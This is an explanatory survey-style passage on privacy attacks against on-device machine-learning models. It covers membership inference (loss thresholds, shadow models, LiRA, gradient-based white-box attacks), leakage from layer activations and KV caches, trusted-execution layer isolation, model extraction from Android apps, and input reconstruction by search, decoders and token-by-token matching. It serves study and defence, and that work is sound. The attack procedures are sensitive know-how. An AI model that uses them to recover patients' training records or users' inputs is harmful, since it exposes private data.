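# Membership inference and leakage of intermediate features in on-device models, and the defences that isolate layers

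## Who can observe a model running on a device, and who is harmed?

On-device inference means running a trained neural network on the phone, watch or camera in a person's hands instead of on a company's server. This helps protect privacy because the user's photographs and messages need not leave the device. However, the device's owner, and other software on the device, may be able to watch the computation. Someone with enough access can read the model's stored numbers and the intermediate values it produces for each input. Researchers have used this access to build two kinds of privacy attack. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the model's training set. In input reconstruction, the attacker recovers an image, text or other input from the intermediate values the model produced for it.

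Such models are now common on phones. Gemini Nano, Android's built-in language model from Google, had reached over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the newest version, Gemini Nano 4, ran on only seven phones at the end of August. Google based it on Gemma 4, its family of open models. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a small member of that family, Gemma 4 E2B, that also runs on Pixel phones. The relationship between Gemini Nano 4 and Gemma 4 matters for security because anyone can download Gemma 4 and study a close relative of the model inside the phone.

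### Layers, weights and activations

A small network might sort photographs into ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. Layer 1 turns those into 100 numbers, layer 2 turns the 100 into 50, and layer 3 turns the 50 into ten, one per class. A final step rescales the ten into confidence scores that add up to one. The class with the highest score is the predicted label.

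Every layer does the same sort of arithmetic. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, an early study of protected hardware for on-device models, write it as

$$a^{l} = f(w^{l} a^{l-1} + b^{l})$$

The list of numbers that arrives at layer $l$ is $a^{l-1}$, and $a^{0}$ is the photograph. The layer multiplies that list by a grid of weights $w^{l}$, adds a list of biases $b^{l}$, and applies a simple function $f$, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result, $a^{l}$, is the layer's activation, also called an intermediate feature.

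Training fixes the small network's 312,860 weights and biases, so they carry traces of the training data and stay the same for every photograph. The network computes 160 new activations from each photograph, so these carry traces of whatever the user has just fed in. An attacker can also use the two together, by running a chosen record through the weights and examining the resulting activations.

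These traces vary with depth. Layers near the input pick up general properties, such as the colours in an image, and their activations can reveal the input quite directly. Layers near the output are more specific to the task, and Mo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the last layer carries the most information about membership. Input reconstruction therefore works best on layers near the input, and membership inference on layers near the output.

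Language models keep an additional store of activations, the KV cache. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention layers compute a "key" vector and a "value" vector for each token. To produce the next token, the model compares the current position with all the earlier keys and uses the matches to decide how much of each earlier value to mix in. The earlier keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them. The cache therefore holds information about every token so far, and it stays in memory while the conversation lasts. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) note in their systematic review of the field, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, that an eavesdropper who obtains the cache may be able to rebuild the whole conversation.

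### Protected hardware and the normal world

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps its memory and computation hidden from the rest of the device, including the operating system. Everything outside the TEE is called the normal world. This includes the operating system, the apps and usually the graphics processor (GPU), which does the heavy arithmetic of neural networks much faster than a TEE can.

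The usual example on phones is Arm's TrustZone. Every memory request in a TrustZone chip carries an extra address bit that marks it as secure or non-secure, and the hardware blocks non-secure requests for secure memory. Many experiments instead use Intel's SGX, which sets aside protected regions called enclaves on PC and server processors. SGX is convenient for researchers, but Mo and colleagues warned that speeds measured on an SGX server don't show how a small device would perform.

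A TEE has little memory and computes slowly, so many designs use layer isolation, running some layers inside the TEE and the rest in the normal world. Suppose the small classifier keeps only layer 3 in the TEE, following the DarkneTZ design. The normal world computes layers 1 and 2 and places layer 2's 50 activations in a shared memory buffer. The TEE reads them, applies layer 3's weights, which no outside program can read, and returns the prediction. An attacker in the normal world still sees all the activations from layers 1 and 2 and whatever the TEE returns.

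The arrangement is only as secure as the TEE. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, a benchmark of layer-isolation defences, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) treat everything inside the TEE as secure. They acknowledge that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing or power draw, may leak data from it, but they do not test these attacks.

### The people in the training data and the person holding the phone

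An app that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer could expose medical information about at least two groups: the patients whose photographs trained the model and the people who use the app.

For the patients, the phone's owner is a possible attacker. Mo and colleagues assume an adversary with full access to the normal world, who could be the user, a malicious third-party app or a compromised operating system. This attacker already has a candidate record, such as a photograph of a colleague's arm, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If all the training photographs came from one cancer clinic, a confident positive result reveals that the colleague was a patient there. The attacker can run the model on any input, as often as needed. The colleague may never have touched the phone, and no precaution on their own device would help.

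The phone's owner can also be the victim, and the attacker is then a malicious process or a compromised operating system. The attacker does not have the input, such as a photograph just taken or a conversation with an assistant, and tries to reconstruct it from activations, for instance ones that another program reads from GPU memory.

An attacker who controls the operating system would often take a photograph straight from the camera rather than reconstruct it. Input reconstruction matters most where the attacker can reach the activations but not the input. For example, a malicious app may have found a leak in GPU memory and nothing else. Or the device may protect the path from the sensor, since TrustZone can bring a camera or microphone under the control of the TEE, as Mo and colleagues point out. A design that then sends activations out to the GPU exposes the input to reconstruction again.

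In 2020, Mo and colleagues wrote that attackers on servers went after users' data, while attackers on edge devices (phones, wearables and household gadgets) went after the model and its training data. That division has since weakened. For example, Tsiatsikas and colleagues review KV-Shield, a 2024 defence that protects users of on-device language models from programs that read their key-value (KV) pairs.

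A defence can easily protect one of these groups and neglect the other. Putting the last layer in the TEE hides the values that reveal the most about membership, but it leaves the early activations, which reveal the most about the user's input, in the normal world. Shielding only the early layers has the opposite weakness. The company that owns the model is also harmed if someone copies it, because it loses intellectual property. This harm is mainly commercial, but the theft also helps attacks on the training data, because a thief can examine a stolen copy without limit.

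### What the attacker gets to see

How well any of these attacks works depends on how much of the computation is visible, and the literature distinguishes three levels of access.

With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's internals, which for the small classifier are all 312,860 weights and biases, plus the 160 activations for any photograph. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, here the ten confidence scores. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class, such as "cat", and not whether the model was 51% or 99% confident. Papers use these terms somewhat differently. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat label-only access as a form of black-box access, and they say layer isolation aims to reduce an on-device attacker's access from white-box to label-only. In their experiments, membership inference against a fully exposed model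 was 1.36 times as accurate as against a model that ran entirely inside a TEE and returned only labels.

They also checked whether label-only output is realistic. For each of eight common on-device tasks, they took the three most downloaded Android apps from three app stores, 24 apps in all, and every one showed its user only a label. This supports the assumption for classification apps, though the sample is small and an assistant that writes whole paragraphs does not fit that category well. The check also covered only what the apps display. Unless a TEE hides the confidence scores, they remain in the normal world's memory, where a more determined attacker can look for them.

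Inference produces activations. Fine-tuning, in which the device continues to train the model on local data, also produces gradients. After running the data forward through the layers, the device measures the prediction error with a loss function, then works backwards to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. These rates of change are the gradients, which the device uses to update the weights.

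An attacker who has a model's weights can compute gradients even if the model never fine-tunes. They can take any record, supply its correct label, and calculate the loss and gradients on a laptop. Fine-tuning adds gradients computed from the user's own data, which the attacker does not have.

Compiling a model gives it little protection against these attacks. Tools such as TensorFlow Lite reduce a model to a version that can run inference but cannot compute gradients. However, Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe REOM, a 2024 tool that converted 92.6% of 244 real TensorFlow Lite models back into a form in which an attacker can use white-box methods.

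### How realistic is white-box access?

The best evidence comes from Android apps. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, gathered about 210,000 app packages dating from 2020 onwards and searched them with ModelXray, a tool that unpacks apps and looks for machine-learning files. They found about 16,500 models. Many apps carried identical files, so about 3,000 of the models were distinct.

Nayan and colleagues' tool could extract 48.81% of the 16,500 models in unprotected form, or roughly 8,000 files. Later accounts, including the one by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, overstate this result by saying that the study extracted all 16,500. Among distinct models, the share was 33.83%, or about 1,000. The gap implies that unprotected models appear in more apps, on average, than protected ones. Nayan and colleagues also found that the success rate rose over the four years they covered, even though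 more defences became available.

Encrypting the model file gives only partial protection, because an app must decrypt the model before using it and an attacker can try to copy the decrypted version from memory. An earlier tool, ModelXtractor, had recovered models protected by three layers of encryption this way. But when Nayan and colleagues tried the tool on ten encrypted models, they could not obtain a complete and useful copy of any of them. Some apps resisted instrumentation or never triggered the model. Others required a phone number from a particular country or an account with a local bank.

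Those obstacles make mass copying difficult, but several of them would do little to stop an attacker who is already a customer of the bank. An attacker also may not need a readable file. DeMistify, another 2024 tool in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, locates the code that an app uses to run its model and generates scripts that call it. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Reusing a model this way does not by itself expose the weights, but it lets the attacker query the model at will.

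All of this concerns models that developers ship inside apps, so it is weaker evidence about models that belong to the operating system, such as Gemini Nano. An experiment on a Mac gives some idea of what an ordinary user can learn about these system models without breaking in. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) examined AFM 3 Core Advanced, one of the models that Apple designed for its own chips. According to 9to5Mac, it has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Simon opened no model file, dumped no memory and left the system's protection switched on. Using tools that come with macOS, he could still see which parts of which files the computer read, how much memory the model occupied and how much power it drew. This is more than strict black-box access but far less than white-box access. To see weights or activations, an attacker would have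 to get past protections that Simon did not try to bypass.

### Whom the defences were built for

Researchers have studied these threats unevenly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched Scopus for peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2025 on the security of on-device inference. They report reviewing 71 papers in their introduction, but their selection table ends with 61, of which 17 are on attacks and 44 on defences.

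| Type of threat | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs (altered to cause a wrong prediction) | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of intellectual property | 4 | 27 |
| Data privacy | 2 | 10 |
| Physical attacks, including side channels | 2 | 3 |
| Integrity (tampering with the model or its inputs) | 2 | 3 |
| Availability (draining the battery, for example) | 1 | 0 |

More than half of the defence papers aim to protect the company that owns the model. The two attack papers on data privacy are also less relevant than that label suggests, because neither involves an attacker reading values on the victim's phone. In one, a server infers membership from models trained jointly on wearable devices. In the other, an attacker reconstructs images from activations that a device has sent to the cloud.

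The imbalance arises partly from the review's search method. A paper qualified only if its title, abstract or keywords contained a phrase such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML", which excluded general work on membership inference. The review also classifies each paper by its main contribution, so the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is listed among the defences even though much of it consists of attacks. Even so, the imbalance matters when judging claims about any particular defence, because a design that keeps a competitor from copying the weights may never have been tested against someone looking for a patient's record or a user's photograph.

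## How can someone tell whether a record was in the training set?

An attacker who wants to know whether a colleague's photograph was used to train a skin-cancer app needs to measure a difference that training creates between training records ("members") and other records ("non-members").

For a classifier, the usual loss on a record is $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the correct label. A confidence of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, and 50% gives 0.69. Training passes over the same records many times, and each step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a few of them. Some of what the model learns also applies to new records, but the rest is particular to the training records, so training records tend to have lower loss than new ones.

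Members also tend to have smaller gradients, because a model that already fits a record well needs little correction. With this loss, the gradient for the correct class's score before the final rescaling is $p - 1$, which is -0.01 at 99% confidence and -0.5 at 50%. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all the weights from values like these.

These are only tendencies. A model can be very confident about an easy photograph that was not in its training set, and most of the work in membership inference goes into distinguishing such photographs from actual training records.

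### The simplest attack

Suppose the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model labels the candidate correctly, and tries this on equal numbers of members and non-members. For members, the guess is right as often as the model is right, which is the training accuracy. For non-members, the guess is right only when the model makes a mistake, which is one minus the test accuracy. Averaging the two gives

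$$\text{attack accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

A model with 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy lets the attacker guess correctly whether a record was in the training set 70% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The attack needs only the predicted label, so a TEE that hides everything else does not stop it.

The difference between the two accuracies, here 40 percentage points, is the generalisation gap. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) measured an attack by its advantage, which is the share of members it flags minus the share of non-members it flags by mistake. They proved that, in general, the expected advantage of the attack above equals the generalisation gap.

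A large generalisation gap is therefore enough to leak membership, but a model with a small gap can leak it too. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a rigged training algorithm. For each training record, the algorithm uses a secret key to generate a scrambled input and a random-looking label, and adds the pair to the training data. Anyone with the key can regenerate the scrambled input for a candidate record and check whether the model returns the matching label. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs, so its generalisation gap barely changes. The algorithm is contrived, but the image classifiers they trained with it leaked membership while losing very little accuracy.

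### Shadow models

The simplest attack ignores the model's confidence scores. To use them, an attacker has to know what scores the model typically gives records in its training set, without knowing which records those are. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) solved this by having the attacker train imitations of the target model, called shadow models.

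To attack the skin-cancer app, the attacker would collect similar photographs and train several classifiers, called shadow models, on some of them, holding back the rest. The attacker would then run both groups through each shadow model, mark the scores "in" or "out", and train another network, the attack model, to tell the two apart. Finally, the attacker would run the colleague's photograph through the real app and give its scores, together with the correct label, to the attack model.

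Shokri and colleagues tried this on models they trained through Google's and Amazon's cloud services, using sets of 10,000 retail records. The median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon. On hospital discharge records from Texas, it was above 70%. The attack still reached 90% on the Google models when they trained the shadow models on synthetic records instead of real ones. They generated these by starting from random records and keeping the changes that raised the target model's confidence. *ML-Leaks* (2018) then reduced the work by using one shadow model instead of several.

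### Why average accuracy misleads

All of these figures are accuracies on tests where about half the candidates are members. An attacker's list of possible patients may contain a much smaller share of members. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are members, and an attack flags 70% of members and 30% of non-members. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 70%. On this list, it flags 7 of the 10 members and 297 of the 990 non-members, so about 98% of the people it flags are non-members.

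Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should judge membership inference attacks by their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The evaluator fixes the share of non-members that the attack may wrongly flag, for example 0.1%, and measures the share of members it correctly identifies.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks to show how average accuracy can hide a serious privacy breach. The first determines with certainty whether a person's record was in the training set for 0.1% of people, and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is useless, while the first is a serious breach for the 0.1%.

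Real attacks have the same problem. Carlini and colleagues trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and flagged every image whose loss fell below a threshold as a member. The attack was 60% accurate on a balanced test. But only 48% of the images in the lowest 1% by loss were members, although the attack should have been most reliable there. Every image in the highest 1% was a non-member, so the attack could confidently identify non-members but not members.

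### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single loss threshold fails because records differ in difficulty. Almost any competent model gets a low loss on a clear photograph of a common mole, while a blurred picture of a rare condition may get a low loss only from a model that trained on it. Carlini and colleagues therefore developed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which compares the target model's confidence on a record with the confidence expected for that record with and without it in the training set.

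The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the candidate record in their training data and half without it. Each model's confidence $p$ in the correct label goes through a rescaling,

$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which spreads out values close to 0 and 1 so that they roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one bell curve to the "in" models, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and another to the "out" models. The last step is to query the target once and compare the heights of the two curves at the value it returns:

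$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve. A large $\Lambda$ is evidence of membership, and the attacker sets the cut-off high enough to keep false positives rare.

Suppose the app is 95% confident about each of two photographs. For the first, the "out" models centre on 60% confidence and the "in" models on 95%. If the rescaled values have a variance of 1, $\Lambda$ is about 25, which is strong evidence that the photograph was in the training set. The second is an easy picture, so the "out" models centre on 94% and the "in" models on 96%. $\Lambda$ is then about 1, which gives the attacker almost no evidence either way.

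The table compares LiRA with the plain loss threshold on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and WikiText-103 (a collection of text). "Caught" means the share of members that the attack flags at the stated false-positive rate.

| Data | Loss threshold: balanced accuracy | Loss threshold: caught at 0.1% | LiRA: balanced accuracy | LiRA: caught at 0.1% | LiRA: caught at 0.001% |
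|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 0.0% | 82.6% | 27.6% | 11.2% |
| WikiText-103 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 1.4% | 0.09% |

On CIFAR-10, the two attacks differ by only about four points in average accuracy, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate one identifies no members and the other identifies one in twelve. Even that rate may be too high when members are rare. With 1,000 members among 100,000 candidates, the stronger attack would correctly flag 84 members and wrongly flag 99 non-members if it performed as it did on CIFAR-10. At a 0.001% false-positive rate, it would correctly flag 22 members and wrongly flag about one non-member.

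The attack detects unusual records more easily than typical ones. When Carlini and colleagues added unusual images to the CIFAR-10 training set, the "in" and "out" curves were further apart for those images than for typical ones, and furthest apart for images with deliberately wrong labels. By the same reasoning, a patient with an unusual-looking lesion would be easier to detect than one with a common mole.

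Training the shadow models takes most of the attack's computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most of their tests, though the benefit levelled off after about 64. Each CIFAR model took six minutes to train, so 256 take about a day. A version that needs less computation trains only "out" models, which the attacker can prepare before choosing a target, and it caught at most a fifth fewer members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The attacker does not need any of the target's training data. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models were trained on entirely separate data from the same source, but less well when the data came from a different source. Guessing the wrong network design usually made little difference, and an attacker who has extracted the model file from an app does not need to guess.

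These results also weaken the case for linking leakage to the generalisation gap. Carlini and colleagues found that one CIFAR-10 model was 100 times as vulnerable as another with an identical gap, and that more accurate models tended to leak more. The ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss may be a better warning sign. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that this ratio is strongly related to LiRA's success, and a developer can calculate it without running an attack. The same paper says LiRA is still widely regarded as the best black-box attack at very low false-positive rates.

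### Adding activations and gradients

Everything so far works from the model's output. A phone's owner who has extracted the model can also see inside it, and Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, built an attack for that situation. It works as follows:

1. Run the candidate record forward through the target model and keep every layer's activations, the output scores and the loss.
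2. Run the calculation backwards to get the gradient of the loss for the weights of each layer.
3. Feed each of these items, along with the correct label, into its own small network, which condenses it into a short list of numbers. The gradients go to convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, and the rest go to ordinary fully connected ones.
4. Join the lists and pass them to a final network, which returns the probability that the record was a member.

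The attack has to learn to recognise members, so in their main experiments Nasr and colleagues trained it on known members of the target's own training set. For CIFAR-100, they used 25,000 of the 50,000 training images, far more than most phone owners could expect to have.

The next table gives their balanced accuracies for five target models. The Texas models classify hospital discharge records and the Purchase models classify shoppers. The "label only" column is calculated from each target model's training and test accuracies, using the simple formula above.

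| Target model | Training / test accuracy | Label only (formula) | Output scores | All layers' activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 99% / 44% | 77.5% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 89% / 73% | 58.0% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100% / 82% | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas | 81.6% / 52% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
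| Purchase | 100% / 80% | 60.0% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Adding activations to the output scores improved the attack by at most 0.4 points. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to how well activations generalise, since early layers compute simple features that look much the same for members and non-members, and most of what later layers leak also appears in the output.

Gradients helped more, by up to 6.6 points. A network may have millions of weights but only tens of thousands of training records, and training pushes the gradients towards zero on those records specifically. DenseNet and ResNet had similar generalisation gaps, but DenseNet, with about 15 times as many weights, leaked far more through its gradients.

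Two of the figures should be read with caution. On AlexNet, the trained attack did worse than checking whether the label was right, so it cannot have been close to the best possible attack. For DenseNet, the paper's introduction gives a black-box accuracy of 54.5%, but its results give 67.7%. The higher figure is more plausible, because checking the label alone should reach about 59%. If the higher figure is right, the advantage of white-box access is much smaller than the introduction suggests.

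An attacker without known members does worse. When Nasr and colleagues trained the white-box attack on a shadow model instead, its accuracy on DenseNet fell from 74.3% to 64.2%. They also tried an unsupervised version, which reached 71.2%, for an attacker who has a pool of records that includes some members but does not know which. It compresses each record's measurements into one number, sorts the numbers into two clusters and labels the cluster with smaller gradients "members".

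These are all average accuracies, so they do not show whether white-box access helps an attacker identify training records with few false positives. Carlini and colleagues partly tested this by adding the overall size of the gradient to LiRA, which improved the average results but made no difference at low false-positive rates. However, they used only that single number, whereas the attack by Nasr and colleagues had the full gradient.

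### Which layers reveal the most?

Nasr and colleagues also attacked AlexNet one layer at a time. Using only the last layer's output gave 74.6% accuracy, the second-to-last layer's activations 74.1%, and the third-to-last layer's 72.9%. Combining all three gave 74.6% again. Accuracy using gradients also fell, from 75.1% for the last layer to 72.6% for the fourth-to-last. Combining all the layers' gradients and outputs gave 75.18%.

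The last layer therefore leaked the most, but only slightly more than neighbouring layers. Hiding it while leaving the layer before it exposed would have reduced this attacker's success by half a percentage point, provided the attacker could still train an attack on the exposed activations. The result comes from one badly overfitted network, but it is a reason to be careful with the common summary that "the last layer leaks most".

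Another approach is to measure how much each layer can memorise. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues did this in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers* (2019), a year before several of them published DarkneTZ. They trained a seven-layer image classifier on half of a data set, the private half. Then, for each layer in turn, they froze all the others and trained two versions of that layer further. One version was trained on only the private half, which encouraged the layer to memorise it. The other was trained on both halves, which encouraged the layer to treat them alike.

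For each version they calculated the generalisation error, meaning the average loss on the other half minus the average loss on the private half. If $\epsilon_s$ is the error of the version that saw only private data and $\epsilon_b$ that of the version that saw everything, the layer's exposure risk is

$$R = \frac{\epsilon_s - \epsilon_b}{\epsilon_s}$$

With errors of 1.0 and 0.4, for example, the risk is 0.6. A layer that behaves the same way after both kinds of training has a risk of zero.

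The first layer had the lowest risk. The risk rose with depth and peaked in the last convolutional layer, the sixth of seven, where it reached 0.63 for two simple data sets (handwritten digits and pictures of clothing) and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The layers ranked in nearly the same order of risk for all three data sets. Mo and colleagues suggest that the later layers memorise details specific to particular images.

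This is indirect evidence for protecting the later layers. The 2019 study ran no membership attack, so a risk of 0.63 can't be converted into a number of people identified. The study also measured what a layer could memorise under extra training, which may differ from what the layer had already memorised.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked activations directly in *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*. They considered companies that let customers query a model for its intermediate features, which gives customers much the same view as a phone owner who can read activations in the normal world. They trained a shadow model on public data, collected each layer's activations for members and non-members, and fitted a separate attack to every layer. Attacks on deeper convolutional layers were consistently more accurate. They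 used the results to decide how strongly to protect each layer during training. They scored each attack on the same records they had used to train it, which can exaggerate the leakage, so the ranking of layers is more informative than the absolute risk.

### Does white-box access help in principle?

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) proved in *White-box vs Black-box* that, under certain assumptions, the best possible attack needs nothing from the model except its loss on the candidate record. The small gains from activations fit this result.

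The proof treats training as a random process that could have ended with many different sets of weights $\theta$. It assumes that the probability of each outcome depends only on the total training loss:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i m_i\, \ell(\theta, z_i)\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if record $z_i$ was in the training set and 0 if it was not, and $T$ sets how random the training is. To test the candidate $z_1$, the attacker compares the probability of the observed weights when $m_1 = 1$ with their probability when $m_1 = 0$. The terms for all the other records are the same in both cases and cancel. What remains is a score,

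$$s = \frac{\tau(z_1) - \ell(\theta, z_1)}{T}$$

where $\tau(z_1)$ is roughly the loss one would expect on this record from models that had not trained on it. A positive score points towards membership. The weights enter only through the loss, so an attacker who can read every one of them has no advantage over an attacker who is told the loss and can estimate $\tau$. Much of LiRA's strength comes from using shadow models to make this kind of comparison for each record.

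Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, rejected the formula's assumption about training. Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps of noticeable size on small random batches, whereas the formula above suits an idealised process whose steps shrink towards zero and whose noise has a particular form. Using a more realistic description of gradient descent near the end of training, they derived a best attack that also depends on the gradients and on the Hessian, a grid of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the final weights.

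The new terms estimate how the candidate would have moved the weights. The most important use $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$, the candidate's gradient adjusted for the curvature $H$. One term measures the size of that movement, and another measures how closely its direction matches the direction in which the remaining training data pushes the weights. An attacker needs the weights to calculate either term.

Suri and colleagues tested the resulting attack on small models. On shopping records, it identified 7.52% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.98% for LiRA. On pictures of clothing, it identified 0.89%, compared with 0.63% for LiRA. LiRA did slightly better on handwritten digits, identifying 0.63% compared with 0.51%.

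The white-box attack also assumes that the attacker knows every other record in the training set. To see whether that knowledge explained the improvement, Suri and colleagues compared the attack with a black-box one that had the same knowledge. The white-box attack had an AUC (the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member) of 0.791, and the black-box attack had 0.737, so access to the weights did seem to help. But the white-box attack became much weaker without full knowledge of the other records, and Suri and colleagues present it as a tool for auditors instead of a practical threat.

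The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so the small ten-class network described earlier, with 312,860 weights and biases, would need about 98 billion entries. An approximation that avoids storing the full Hessian worked almost as well in the tests, but it is still slow for each record, and the largest networks tested were tiny compared with phone models.

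The reply undermines the proof but doesn't show that a realistic white-box attacker gains much. Researchers still rely on the older conclusion. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) focuses on black-box attacks on the grounds that they are nearly as effective as white-box ones and that real attackers rarely have white-box access. The second reason is weak for models inside apps, since Nayan and colleagues could extract thousands of unprotected ones.

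The loss-only argument is also easy to misapply to phones. Its proof assumes a "black-box" attacker who knows the loss, which requires the model's confidence in the correct label, but many apps show only the label. If a TEE hides the confidence scores, the theorem does not imply that exposing the remaining internals is harmless, because an attacker may be able to use exposed activations to recover some of the information in those scores.

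### Language models

An attacker can also compute a loss from a language model's output by running a candidate sentence through the model and checking how much probability it assigns to each successive token. If these probabilities are unusually high, the sentence may have been in the training text, or it may just be a common phrase. As with photographs, an example can have a low loss because it is easy, whether or not the model was trained on it.

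The WikiText-103 figures above come from such a test. Carlini and colleagues divided the text into a million sentences and trained a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on half of them for 20 passes. The plain loss threshold did no better than chance. LiRA reached 65.6% balanced accuracy, higher than on CIFAR-10, but identified only 1.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidate sentences were members, LiRA would correctly flag 14 of them and wrongly flag 99 non-members.

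These results date from 2021 and do not transfer directly to an assistant such as Gemini Nano. Developers typically train a large language model on most of its text only once or a few times, so a single sentence is less likely to leave a trace than it would be after 20 passes. The attack is also much harder to mount, because almost no individual could train even 64 shadow copies of a model with billions of weights. An open relative such as Gemma 4 could serve as a rough comparison, but it is a poor substitute for an "out" model because it may have been trained on the same sentence. Fine-tuning on a small private collection, such as a clinic's notes, is closer to the GPT-2 experiment because the model is trained on the same few records repeatedly, and an attacker may be able to create shadow models by repeating only the fine-tuning step.

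Attacks on a language model's internal activations would work like the layer-by-layer attack by Meng and colleagues, but would use each token's hidden values instead of image features. However, their measurements cover convolutional layers, which are typical of image models. Their finding that deeper layers leak more is a reasonable starting guess for language models, but it needs to be tested on them before anyone uses it to decide which layers of an assistant to hide.

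## How can an input be reconstructed from activations?

Rebuilding a photograph from its activations is hard. In the small ten-class network, the first layer turns the 3,072 numbers in a photograph into 100 activations. An attacker who knows the weights gets at most one equation about the pixels from each activation, and 100 equations cannot determine 3,072 unknowns. A huge number of different pixel grids would produce exactly the same activations, and nearly all of them would look like random noise. To find the right one, the attacker also has to use knowledge of what real photographs look like.

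### Searching for the input

One method treats reconstruction as a search. The attacker starts with random noise $x'$, runs it through the exposed layers $F$, and compares the result with the observed activations $a$. Backpropagation, which in training shows how to adjust the weights, here shows how to adjust each pixel to bring the two closer. After many small adjustments, the attacker keeps the $x'$ that minimises

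$$\lVert F(x') - a \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x')$$

Here $R$ is a penalty for unnatural inputs, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A common penalty for images, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is much higher for static than for smooth surfaces with a few sharp edges.

Reconstructing text takes an extra step because words cannot be adjusted gradually. A language model first looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The attacker can search for embeddings instead, adjusting their numbers gradually, and then choose the token whose embedding in the table is closest to each result.

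A search needs no training data, but it needs the model's weights, and the attacker has to repeat it for every input.

### Training a decoder

The attacker can instead train a second network, called a decoder, to turn activations back into inputs. They run many of their own photographs through the target model, record the activations, and train the decoder on the pairs. The attacker must be able to run the model and read its activations, but doesn't need its weights.

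Most of the computation goes into training the decoder, which happens only once. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) reported that its decoder then took about 5 milliseconds per image on a GPU, compared with 6 seconds for an earlier search method. However, a decoder fills in missing detail with whatever was typical of its training images, so part of a convincing reconstruction may be invented.

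### Testing one token at a time

For text, an attacker can sometimes recover the exact input by trial and error, but cannot test every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible 100-token prompts, a number with 470 digits.

In most current language models, however, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker can try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the one that reproduces the activations observed there, and move on to the second position with the first token known. For a 100-token input, this takes at most $100 \times 50{,}000$, or 5 million, trials, which would take under an hour and a half at 1,000 trials per second.

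The attacker needs the activations at every position and a copy of the model to test candidate tokens. The attack also requires that different tokens produce distinguishable activations.

### Photographs from deep inside a network

In split computing, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. Engineers once hoped that running enough layers on the phone would prevent the server from recovering the user's photograph.

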